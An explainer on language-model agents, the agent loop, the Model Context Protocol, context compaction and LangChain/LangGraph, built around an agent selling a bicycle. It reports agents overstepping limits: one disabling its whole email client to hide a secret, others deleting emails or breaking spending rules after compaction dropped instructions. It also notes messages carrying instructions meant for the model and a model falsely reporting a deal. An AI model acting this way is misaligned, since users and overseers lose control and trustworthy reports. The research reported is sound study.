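# Language Model Assistants as Agents, Companions and Negotiators, and the Frameworks Used to Build Them

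## What it means for a language model to act for someone

A language model assistant is a program that answers questions, writes text and, increasingly, carries out tasks for a person who instructs it in ordinary language. It is built on a language model such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Developers train the model, a very large statistical program, to predict how text continues, first on text from books and the web and then on examples of helpful conversation. The finished model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time.

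The model's input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the people running the assistant write in advance and the user normally does not see. It might give the assistant a name, describe its job and list the requests it should turn down. The user's message comes after the system prompt.

A language model on its own produces text and cannot act on the outside world. If someone asks it to sell a bicycle, it can write an advertisement, and it can also write that it has posted the advertisement, but no advertisement will appear unless separate software reads the model's output and posts it. Developers usually connect the two through a tool call, a structured request in which the model names a function and gives the details to run it with. Google's *Function calling*, a manual for developers who build on Gemini, uses the example of scheduling a meeting. The model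 supplies the attendees, date, time and topic, and the developer's own application has to create the meeting and report back.

### Agents, chatbots and workflows

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The software carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Definitions vary between disciplines, but this one is close to the one in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six such agents email accounts and control of their own computers, then had twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. According to the paper, these agents differed from ordinary chat assistants in that they performed actions instead of only describing them.

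A chatbot takes in a message and returns a reply, and the user does whatever has to happen next. A workflow can act, but only along paths that a programmer set out in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, gives the example of a customer service system in which a model sorts each query as a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and the code then sends it down the path for that type. In an agent, the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one, until the task is complete or it reaches a limit on the number of steps. Anthropic advised developers to use agents only where nobody can predict the steps, because agents cost more and their errors can compound. The distinction between workflows and agents is not sharp, because some workflows also leave many decisions to the model. For example, Anthropic counts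 as a workflow a system in which one model breaks a job into subtasks that no programmer specified and hands them to other models.

Some common products are close to the line between chatbots and agents. Suppose a bot only drafts replies, and a buyer writes to ask whether a bicycle is still for sale. The software passes the message to a model, and the draft waits until the user presses send. This bot is a chatbot because the user performs the only action. It becomes an agent if the model can first search the user's inbox for the original receipt, then search again for the repair history before drafting, because the software then carries out a chain of actions that the model selects. It is a fairly harmless agent, since it can read messages but cannot send them.

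A script that calls a model once can have more effect on the world and still be a very small workflow rather than an agent. Suppose a program takes each new advertisement at midnight, has a model translate it into Spanish and publishes the translation without anyone checking it. The programmer decided that the translation would be published, and the model had no part in anything after its single reply.

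A timer starts an assistant that runs on a schedule, just as it starts that script, but the assistant is an agent because the model chooses the steps that follow. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant software that Shapira's team used, prompts the model every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist. The model either replies that nothing needs attention or begins to act, such as by answering an email. Claude Duet, a personal assistant that Anthropic introduced in October 2026, can check a user's email, calendar and other apps every few hours and contacts the user only when something needs approval or attention, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*.

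Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use the timers to work steadily towards a goal, but the agents hardly ever did. They kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, including one whose owner had told it to act on its own. Faulty scheduling may partly explain this, since many timed jobs failed to start, but the pattern continued after the team repaired the set-up.

### Companions and negotiators

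The terms agent, chatbot and workflow describe how a system works, while companion and negotiator describe its purpose. A companion is an assistant designed for a continuing personal relationship with its user. It remembers earlier conversations, keeps a steady personality and offers company as its main service. It doesn't need tools, and many companions are chatbots with a memory. A negotiator is an agent that exchanges offers with another party to reach an agreement on the user's behalf. It needs tools, at least for sending messages and accepting an offer.

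One assistant can be both companion and negotiator for the same person, and long-term memory and access to many apps make this more likely. A user might talk to an assistant every evening about a difficult month, mention that the rent is due on Friday, and ask it the next morning to sell something. The model then bargains with the rent deadline in its context, and that is the fact that would help the buyer most. A separate negotiator given only the item and the price could not reveal the deadline.

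### A bicycle for sale

Suppose a user tells the assistant to sell their used bicycle, asking for $80 and accepting no less than $50. The assistant can post on a local classifieds site, message buyers there, and read the user's calendar to arrange a viewing.

Several parties have a stake in what the agent does. The *user* is the person the agent acts for. The *deployer* is the company or person that builds a model into an assistant and runs it, and so writes the system prompt and decides which tools the assistant has. The *provider* trains and supplies the model, and shapes its general behaviour before any deployer or user interacts with it. The *counterpart* is the party the agent negotiates with, here the buyer or the buyer's own agent. A *bystander* is anyone else the agent's actions affect, such as a housemate whose working hours are in the calendar and who would rather not have a stranger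 know when the flat is empty.

One person or company can hold more than one of these positions. Anthropic is both provider and deployer of Claude Duet. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home is both deployer and user. Shapira's team call that person the owner, and call everyone else who talks to the agent, apart from the provider, a non-owner. They also warn that an account's display name does not prove the authority behind it, which matters in a sale among strangers. The positions also depend on which agent is being described. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses, so each agent's user is the other agent's counterpart. Each side also has information that the other lacks, such as the $50 in the bicycle sale. The customers' agents start without information about which business can fill an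 order or at what price, and the businesses' agents lack information about what a customer can afford.

An agent's *mandate* is what the user has authorised it to do, including any limits. (Google's protocol for payments by agents uses the word more narrowly, for a cryptographically signed record of what a user has approved.) In the bicycle example, the user gave two clear prices but did not mention whether the agent may tell a buyer about the $50 limit, should accept $50 from the first person who writes, or may claim that somebody else is interested. An offer of $50 that requires the seller to deliver the bicycle across town meets the limit as stated, but perhaps not as the user meant it.

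*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A model interviewed each employee about what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain, and the answers went into a system prompt for that person's agent. The agents then closed deals without asking anyone for approval. In one of the trial markets, a seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bicycle in need of repair for about $75, the buyer's agent countered with $55, and they settled on $65.

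### Degrees of autonomy

An assistant that closes the sale does more without the user than one that only writes to buyers. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) adapted the levels of autonomy that engineers use for self-driving cars into a scale for artificial agents in general. Her examples come mostly from robotics. The last column of the table applies each level to the bicycle sale.

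| Level | Mirsky's example | The bicycle sale |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | A factory arm repeats fixed motions even when the part is missing | A script reposts the advertisement every day, even after the sale |
| L1, support | A grammar checker suggests corrections for the user to approve | The assistant drafts replies and the user sends them |
| L2, occasional autonomy | A robotic vacuum cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles | The assistant haggles over the price, and the user has to notice when the talk moves on to something else |
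| L3, limited autonomy | A surgical robot sutures a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding | The assistant recognises that an offer to swap the bicycle for a guitar is outside its mandate and asks the user |
| L4, full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot runs a fenced site, and supervisors can override it | The assistant handles everything down to the handover, and the user can step in at any point |
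| L5, full autonomy | A farm management system revises its own long-term strategy without oversight | The assistant decides whether the bicycle should go at all |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) presents another scale, which defines each level by the user's role. At the top level, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs but can't redirect the agent.

For assistants, the step from L2 to L3 matters most. Agents at both levels can complete a subtask alone, but an L3 agent can also recognize when a situation is beyond its abilities and hand control back before doing damage. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agent must monitor its own limits and start the handover itself, so stopping and waiting for help does not qualify. They judged their own agents to be at L2. The agents sent email, ran commands and managed files, and they sometimes referred suspicious messages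 to their owners, but not reliably. One agent that was trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. An L3 agent would have told its owner that it could not delete the message.

That verdict is the researchers' interpretation of what they saw, not a measurement. It also shows an ambiguity in the scale, since a level can describe what an agent has permission to do or what it has the judgement to do. The same agents had unrestricted use of their machines and could rewrite their own instructions, while their owners could intervene. Those permissions are closer to L4. Much of the risk in delegation comes from the gap between an agent's permissions and its judgement.

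Deployers can use fixed rules to limit what a model may do for a user. Claude Duet cannot complete a purchase without the user's approval, and it may not trade stocks or move money between accounts even with approval. Rules like these work however poor the model's judgement is, but they cover only the situations the deployer anticipated.

### From software agents to always-on assistants

The idea of handing a sale to software is about thirty years old. *Kasbah* (Chavez and Maes, 1996) presented a website from the MIT Media Lab where users created agents to buy and sell for them. A seller entered a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and the agent lowered the asking price from the first to the second by the deadline, along a linear, quadratic or cubic curve. In one example, a graduating student wants to sell a bicycle before leaving, with a desired price of $80 and a lowest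 acceptable price of $50. With the linear setting and a deadline of *T* days, the asking price on day *t* is 80 − 30 × (*t*/*T*) dollars, or $65 halfway through. Users could also require the agent to get their approval before a deal became final.

Kasbah's agents used no artificial intelligence, as Chavez and Maes stated. They could query another agent about what it was trading and at what price, and accept or reject an offer. A buyer could not plead with such an agent, tell it a story or slip it an instruction. Other early assistants acted unprompted but did not bargain. Mirsky mentions Electric Elves, a research system that rescheduled meetings for absent users without asking them, and Clippy, the Microsoft Office helper of the late 1990s that offered unrequested help.

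Language models that use tools began to attract attention in 2022. In ReAct, a research paper published that October, a model alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. The first version of LangChain, a code library, or framework, of ready-made parts for connecting models to documents, tools and other software, appeared on 24 October 2022. LangChain's *Announcing our $10M seed round led by Benchmark* (2023) names ReAct and a similar paper, Self-Ask, as part of the background to that release. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, its founder, Chase (2025), remembers the first version as a side project of perhaps 800 lines. ChatGPT came out a month after that version, and developers who wanted to build on language models quickly adopted the library.

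In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal in plain language and let it set its own subtasks, search the web and save files. It attracted a great deal of attention but often got stuck repeating the same steps. Over the next two years models became better at using tools, and by October 2025 Chase described "agent" as synonymous with the loop of tool calls.

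Later assistants keep running after the user leaves. OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines, first appeared in November 2025 under another name. The large companies released their own versions in 2026. According to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*, each of these gives an agent its own computer in the cloud and a memory that lasts from one task to the next, and the agent keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, shortly after Meta launched Muse. Google's Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Calendar and other Google services even when the user's phone is off. On 21 October, Anthropic (2026) opened a research preview of Claude Duet, which sends users an unprompted morning briefing based on their email and calendar.

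## How a model's text becomes an action

The always-on assistants of 2026 run on the same basic loop as a coding agent that works for five minutes. Developers call this loop the agent loop and the software that runs it a harness or scaffold.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. In general form, with the checks and limits that deployers usually add, it has seven steps:

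1. Assemble the context: the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and a record of everything done so far.
2. Send the context to the model and collect its output.
3. If the output contains no tool call, deliver it to the user as the answer and stop.
4. If it contains a tool call, check that the function exists, that the arguments have the right form and that the deployer's rules allow the call.
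5. Run the function. If the call failed a check, write an error message instead.
6. Add the call and its result (or the error message) to the record.
7. Stop if the run has reached its limit on steps, time or cost. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The model keeps nothing from one pass to the next, so the text that the harness assembles in step 1 must include all the information about the task that the model needs.

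The tool descriptions are part of that text. Each one gives a function's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes, usually in JSON, a common notation for structured data. For the bicycle sale, a function that posts advertisements might have this description:

```json
{
  "name": "create_listing",
  "description": "Post an item for sale on the classifieds site",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
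    "properties": {
      "title": {"type": "string"},
      "price": {"type": "number", "description": "Asking price in dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["title", "price"]
  }
}
```

Suppose that, besides setting the two prices, the user has told the assistant to check with them before promising to deliver the bicycle. The model's first output could then be a request in the format it learned in training:

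```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "create_listing",
  "arguments": {"title": "Used city bicycle", "price": 80}
}
```

The harness checks the request, runs the function and adds the result to the record under the same identifier, so that the model can match the two:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "output": {"status": "published", "listing_id": "B417"}
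}
```

On the next pass the model has nothing left to do, so it writes a short message to the user and the loop stops. When a buyer replies the next morning, the harness starts the loop again with the whole history in the context. The full sale might take five tool calls:

| Call | What the model requests | What the harness adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create_listing`, price 80 | Published as B417 |
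| 2 | `read_messages`, listing B417 | A buyer offers $60 and wants to collect the bicycle on Saturday |
| 3 | `find_free_time`, day "Saturday" | Error: the day must be a date, such as 2026-11-28 |
| 4 | `find_free_time`, day "2026-11-28" | The user is free from 10:00 to 12:00 |
| 5 | `accept_offer`, price 60, collection at 10:00 | Accepted |

The third call failed because the model gave the name of a day where the function needed a date. The harness put the error message in the record, and the model corrected the call on the next pass.

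Checking the form of a call would not stop the model from accepting $40, since 40 is a valid number. The deployer can add a rule to step 4 that rejects any price below $50, and frameworks such as LangChain let deployers insert such rules into the loop as "middleware". The user's instruction about delivery is harder to enforce. The price has its own field in the tool call, but the model could promise delivery in any sentence of a message to the buyer, and a simple rule cannot recognise every wording.

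Step 3 can also fail, because the harness treats any output without a tool call as the final answer. If the model writes that it has accepted the offer but never requested `accept_offer`, the run ends and the user receives a false report.

### From worked examples to trained behaviour

The early version of this method relied on imitation. *ReAct* (2022) gave a model a few worked examples in which people had typed their thoughts next to the actions they took, and the model continued the pattern. An ordinary agent picks each step from a set of actions *A*. ReAct enlarged the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. A step from *L* is a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world but becomes part of the context and so affects which action the model picks next.

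Researchers disagree about whether the thoughts helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested this in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It found that performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and that the gains did not come from mixing thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance. The criticism applies to models that learned the method from a few examples in the prompt. Current agents mostly don't learn it this way, because providers now train the behaviour into the model.

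In June 2023 OpenAI added function calling to the interface developers use to reach its models. Developers could describe their functions in a standard format, and OpenAI had trained the models to answer with a function name and arguments. Until then, developers had to extract the action from ordinary prose, and an unexpected phrase could break the program.

*ReAct* included early training experiments and named reinforcement learning as a promising next step. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. For an agent, an attempt is a whole run of the loop, with real tools and real error messages. Some developers also train the model to manage its own records during the run. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that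 the company Cursor has its coding model, Composer, summarise its own work as part of this training.

The method works best where a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes this limit in its summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In a bicycle sale, for example, a program can easily check whether the bicycle sold and for how much, but not whether the seller would have been happy with how the agent described it.

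### The Model Context Protocol

Every tool needs code that connects it to the harness. Without a common standard, ten assistants and a hundred services would need up to a thousand separate connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, reduces that number by giving assistants and services one format to support.

The protocol divides the work among three pieces of software. The *host* is the application the user runs, such as Codex or a personal assistant, and it contains the agent loop. The *server* is a program that offers tools from a particular service, such as a calendar or a classifieds site. The *client* is a component inside the host that handles the connection to one server, so a host connected to three servers has three clients.

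To discover tools, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and arguments. The host adds these descriptions to the model's context. When the model produces a call to one of the tools, the client passes it on as a `tools/call` request, the server runs the function, and the result returns to the loop. The model can use the tools without any information about the protocol. In an example from Bolin, a weather server's forecast tool appears in the same list as Codex's own tools, under a name that combines the server and the function.

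The host's protections do not automatically extend to the server. Codex restricts which files and network connections its built-in command tool can use, but Bolin notes that these restrictions do not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own. Someone who connects a classifieds server to an assistant therefore relies on that server's developers to enforce restrictions. Connecting it also lets strangers' messages into the model's context, and these can contain instructions meant for the model.

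In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts many open-source projects. Contributors submit written proposals for changes, and a group of maintainers decides on them. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of 25 November 2025 formalised this governance structure, along with working groups and interest groups.

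The main change in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is that the protocol no longer has sessions. Previously, a client and server exchanged messages to open a connection, and the server had to keep a record of the client afterwards. A service that ran on many machines had to send each client's requests to the same machine or give all the machines access to the same records. Under the new Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it. The project also announced a formal policy for retiring old features, and clients may now store a server's list of tools for as long as the server permits.

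Some tasks still need a server to connect one call with the next. For these, the server issues an identifier that later calls include as an ordinary argument. A server can also return an identifier for a slow job instead of a result, as PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* explains. When the model has to supply these identifiers itself, they must stay in its context.

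The new version breaks compatibility with the old one, but most developers had little to do at first. GitHub (2026), whose MCP server supported the new version before its release, reported that the protocol's main code libraries still worked with older software. AAIF's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) presented the release as a step from a practical way of connecting tools to something easier to run and extend.

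### The context window and what a summary leaves out

Each pass through the loop makes the record longer. A model's context window limits how much text it can handle at one step, counting both input and output. Developers measure the window in tokens (words or parts of words). Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and use up the whole window.

Because the harness sends the whole record with every call, the total text sent grows much faster than the record itself. If each step adds *k* tokens, then over *n* steps the harness sends *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 50 steps of 1,000 tokens, that is 1,275,000 tokens, although the final record has only 50,000. Providers avoid most of the extra computation by reusing their work on any opening stretch of text that has not changed since the last call. The saving disappears if something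 near the beginning changes. Codex once lost it by listing MCP tools in a different order from one call to the next.

When the record approaches the limit, the harness usually compacts it by prompting the model to summarise the work so far, discarding the record and continuing from the summary. Most harnesses do this when the window is about 90–95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. Codex now uses a version that encrypts part of the shortened record, so users can't read that part to check whether an instruction was kept.

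A summary tends to preserve the goal and the progress made but lose instructions about how to do the work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call these instructions side constraints. Removing one changes which behaviour is acceptable but leaves the goal the same. In the bicycle sale, "sell the bicycle" is the goal and "check with me before promising delivery" is a side constraint.

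After reports that an agent had deleted a user's emails, Wang and colleagues tested how this might happen. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary and sent a short message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary. It was missing from 75 summaries in total, so most of the agents that had lost it still deleted nothing. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13.

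*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models break rules after compaction because the summary omits the rules or because the session is long, since models also tend to overlook details in long texts. Chen gave seven models rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later a request that would break the rule. No model broke a rule that was still in the context, but after compaction they broke the rules in 30% of cases. A further test with one model, GLM-5.1, showed that the cause was the missing rule, not the length of the text. The model never broke the rule in the long, uncompacted session. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary left the rule out, and in none when Chen put it back by hand.

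Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness resends in full, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's instruction. Compaction also increased violations of arbitrary local rules, such as a spending limit, far more than violations of general norms like protecting personal data, which models tend to follow without a reminder. A user's mandate consists largely of local rules. Chen's sessions were short and he forced the summaries to be very brief, so his percentages probably overstate the effect in everyday use.

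Salle and colleagues used more realistic conditions, with long programming tasks and some of the strongest models of early 2026. One task came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet for the models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real users' sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A deployer who checks only whether agents finish their tasks would not notice the missing instructions.

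Wang and colleagues had a separate component collect the side constraints and attach them to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the ordinary methods they tested. Chen eliminated the violations by attaching the original rule, which added about 47 tokens. An assistant that sells things for people could keep the mandate outside the conversation in the same way. The model could still fail to follow the mandate, so it is safer to enforce a hard limit such as the $50 in code.

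### Compounding error

Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | less than 0.01% |
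| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The calculation shows why small improvements in reliability make much longer tasks possible, but its assumptions do not fit real agents well. For one thing, errors are not independent. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, normally runs each task six times. If an agent had an independent 50% chance of success each time, it would succeed on all six runs for about 1.6% of tasks and fail on all six for another 1.6%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near the limit of its abilities, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Success depends largely on whether the task contains something the model can't do, and repeating such a task doesn't help.

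Errors within a run also depend on each other. If an agent misreads the day of a viewing, its reply to the buyer, the calendar entry and the reminder will all be wrong, because each relies on the same mistaken line in the record.

Agents can also recover from errors, as the model did in the bicycle sale when it corrected the date. If an agent that gets 99% of its steps right repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%. Recovery depends on feedback and on actions that the agent can undo. A programming agent has both, because it can run its code, read the error and edit the file. A selling agent that has told a buyer about the $50 limit gets no error message and can't take the information back.

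### How long a task agents can complete

METR expresses an agent's performance as a time horizon. It gives the same tasks to agents and human professionals, and records how long the humans take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% or 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent can keep running. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

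In May 2026 METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The first is at least 5.2 times the second. If the model had failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, the ratio would be about 3.1 (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The larger ratio fits the pattern in METR's results for GPT-5, in which a model fails some fairly short tasks but completes much longer ones. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would matter more to someone who lets an agent handle their money. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

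The longest horizons are very uncertain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models solve too many of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

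In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks by publishing new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. When the models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

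Most of METR's earlier tasks are software problems with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Few jobs are like that, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam therefore argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He relies on figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own staff's use of AI. Agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

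Naam compares these figures with projections for the newest models and finds gaps of 41 and 33 times. The horizon METR actually measured, 3 hours and 6 minutes, is about 21 times the Google figure and 12 times the OpenAI figure, but it belongs to an older model and so understates the gaps. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while an expert who already knows the work could be up to ten times faster, by an estimate Naam cites. That could explain most of the gap with the measured horizon, but not the gap with the projections.

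## LangChain, LangGraph and other agent frameworks

The agent loop itself takes only a few lines of code. In simplified Python, it looks like this:

```python
while True:
    reply = call_model(record, tools)
    record.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        break
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        record.append(run_tool(call))
```

This loop is enough for a demonstration, but not for an assistant that sells a bicycle over several days. The classifieds site may not respond, the user may not approve an offer until the next morning, and the computer may restart in the meantime. An agent framework is a code library that provides the loop and ready-made solutions to these problems. LangChain is one of the oldest, and its developers have described what went wrong with earlier versions.

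### What a framework adds to the loop

Each model provider has its own format for messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning. LangChain converts these to a common format, so a developer can often switch providers by changing the model's name. Without a common format, switching providers often breaks the parts of an application that display and store conversations, according to Runkle (2025) in *LangChain and LangGraph Agent Frameworks Reach v1.0 Milestones*.

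LangChain also saves developers work when they add tools. The developer writes an ordinary function, such as one that posts an advertisement, and LangChain generates the description for the model from the function's name, arguments and comments. If the function fails, LangChain can return the error to the model or repeat the same call without involving the model.

LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* describes a component that retries failed calls up to two times by default. It waits *d* × *b*ⁿ seconds before retry *n*, counting from zero, where *d* is the initial delay and *b* is the growth factor. By default, *d* is 1 and *b* is 2, so the waits are about one and two seconds, with a random variation of up to 25%.

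Retries are safe for reading messages but can cause trouble when a call changes something. If the classifieds site publishes an advertisement but the confirmation gets lost, a retry posts the advertisement again. The developer can exclude tools that make changes from retries, or attach an identifier to each request so that the site can ignore duplicates.

Refusals need separate handling because providers report them as successful responses, so the agent loop would otherwise end as if the work were done. LangChain has one component that turns a refusal into an error and another that sends the request to a different model. The first detects only refusals that the provider has marked, not those the model writes as ordinary text.

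Frameworks also help developers find out why a run failed. A trace records each model call, tool call and result in order, so the developer can see, for example, that the agent misread the date before it booked the viewing. LangChain sells its tracing product, LangSmith, separately from its free frameworks.

### From chains to graphs

Early versions of LangChain organised programs as *chains*, which are fixed series of steps. For example, a chain could insert a seller's notes into a prompt, send it to a model to get a list of features, and then put that list into a second prompt to get an advertisement. From November 2022, LangChain also offered an agent that called tools in a loop, according to the company's *Agent Middleware* (2025).

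Many programs need something between the two. A developer may want the model to haggle freely but always check the calendar before it accepts an offer. LangGraph, which the company released in early 2024, lets developers specify which steps are fixed and which the model chooses. The original chains are now in a separate package for old code, `langchain-classic`.

### State, nodes and edges

A LangGraph program has three parts, which LangChain defines as follows:

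- The *state* is the data that the steps share, such as the messages so far and the offers received. Each named value in the state can have a *reducer*, a function that combines the current value with an update.
- A *node* is a function that reads the state, does some work and returns updates to it. It can call a model or run ordinary code.
- An *edge* determines which node runs next. A normal edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge runs a function that chooses the destination based on the state.

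If a node returns an update *u* for a value *v* with reducer *r*, the new value is *r*(*v*, *u*). Without a reducer, the update replaces the old value. Suppose the state holds an asking price of 80 and a list of offers, [55], and a node returns the new offer [60]. With a reducer that joins lists, the offers become [55, 60]. Without it, they become [60], and the agent loses the earlier offer. The asking price stays at 80 in both cases because the node didn't update it.

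LangGraph runs the nodes in rounds called *super-steps*, a design based on Pregel, Google's system for processing very large graphs. Nodes active in the same round run in parallel, and the reducers apply their updates to the state. The edges then determine which nodes run in the next round. The run ends when no node is active and no messages are in transit.

Edges can lead back to earlier nodes, so a run could continue forever. To prevent this, LangGraph stops a run after a set number of super-steps, 10,007 by default in recent versions. A simple agent uses one super-step for the model and one for its tools, so the default allows about 5,000 model calls. A bicycle sale should need far fewer, so a deployer who wants to control costs has to set a lower limit.

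### How a run pauses for approval

A developer can attach a *checkpointer* to the graph to save a copy of the state, called a *checkpoint*, at every super-step. The checkpointer stores these under a thread ID, which the application chooses to identify one continuing task, such as the sale of this bicycle. If the computer crashes, the run can continue from the last checkpoint. Developers can also rerun the graph from an earlier checkpoint with a different prompt to see what changes.

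Checkpoints also make it possible to wait for a person. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes the procedure, which in the bicycle sale would work like this:

1. A node calls the function `interrupt()` with a question for the user, such as whether to accept $60 with collection on Saturday at 10:00.
2. LangGraph stops the node, saves the state under the thread ID and passes the question to the application, which shows it to the user.
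3. Nothing runs until the user answers. This can take a week, and the application can shut down in the meantime if the checkpoints are in a database.
4. The application starts the graph again with the same thread ID and the user's answer.
5. LangGraph loads the state and runs the interrupted node again from the beginning. This time `interrupt()` returns the answer, and the node continues.

The node restarts in step 5, so if it tells the buyer that it needs to check with the owner and then calls `interrupt()`, the buyer receives the message twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the interrupt or in a separate node. It also advises them to check again after a long pause whether circumstances have changed, since the buyer may have withdrawn the offer overnight.

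The application must also indicate that it is resuming the run. If it sends an ordinary message with the old thread ID, LangChain treats that message as new work on the saved state rather than as the answer to the question. If it uses a new thread ID, the agent starts with an empty state.

Eino, a framework for the Go programming language, also saves the state and reruns the interrupted node. According to CloudWeGo's *Eino* manual, versions before 0.7.0 gave the node an empty input the second time, so developers had to save the original input themselves.

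### create_agent and middleware

LangChain and LangGraph both reached version 1.0 on 20 October 2025. According to LangChain's *What's new in LangGraph v1*, the LangGraph release left state, nodes and edges unchanged. LangChain changed much more, and `create_agent` became its standard way to build an agent. This function takes a model, a list of tools and a system prompt, and builds the agent's loop as a LangGraph program.

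Developers change this loop's behaviour with *middleware*, code that runs at set points in the loop, called hooks. A test version in September 2025 had three hooks, and LangChain lists six for the finished version. The last column of the table gives a possible use for each hook in the bicycle sale.

| Hook | When it runs | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `before_agent` | Before the loop starts | Load the user's two prices |
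| `before_model` | Before each model call | Shorten a long history |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | Withhold `accept_offer` until a buyer has made an offer |
| `after_model` | After each reply from the model | Check the reply for the user's address |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | Block an acceptance below $50 |
| `after_agent` | After the loop ends | Save the agreed price and time |

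A developer can combine several pieces of middleware. They run in list order before the model call and in reverse order after it, so the first piece surrounds all the others.

LangChain includes middleware for common needs. When the history reaches a chosen length, the *summarisation* middleware replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones. The system prompt is a separate input to `create_agent`, so summarising the history does not affect it.

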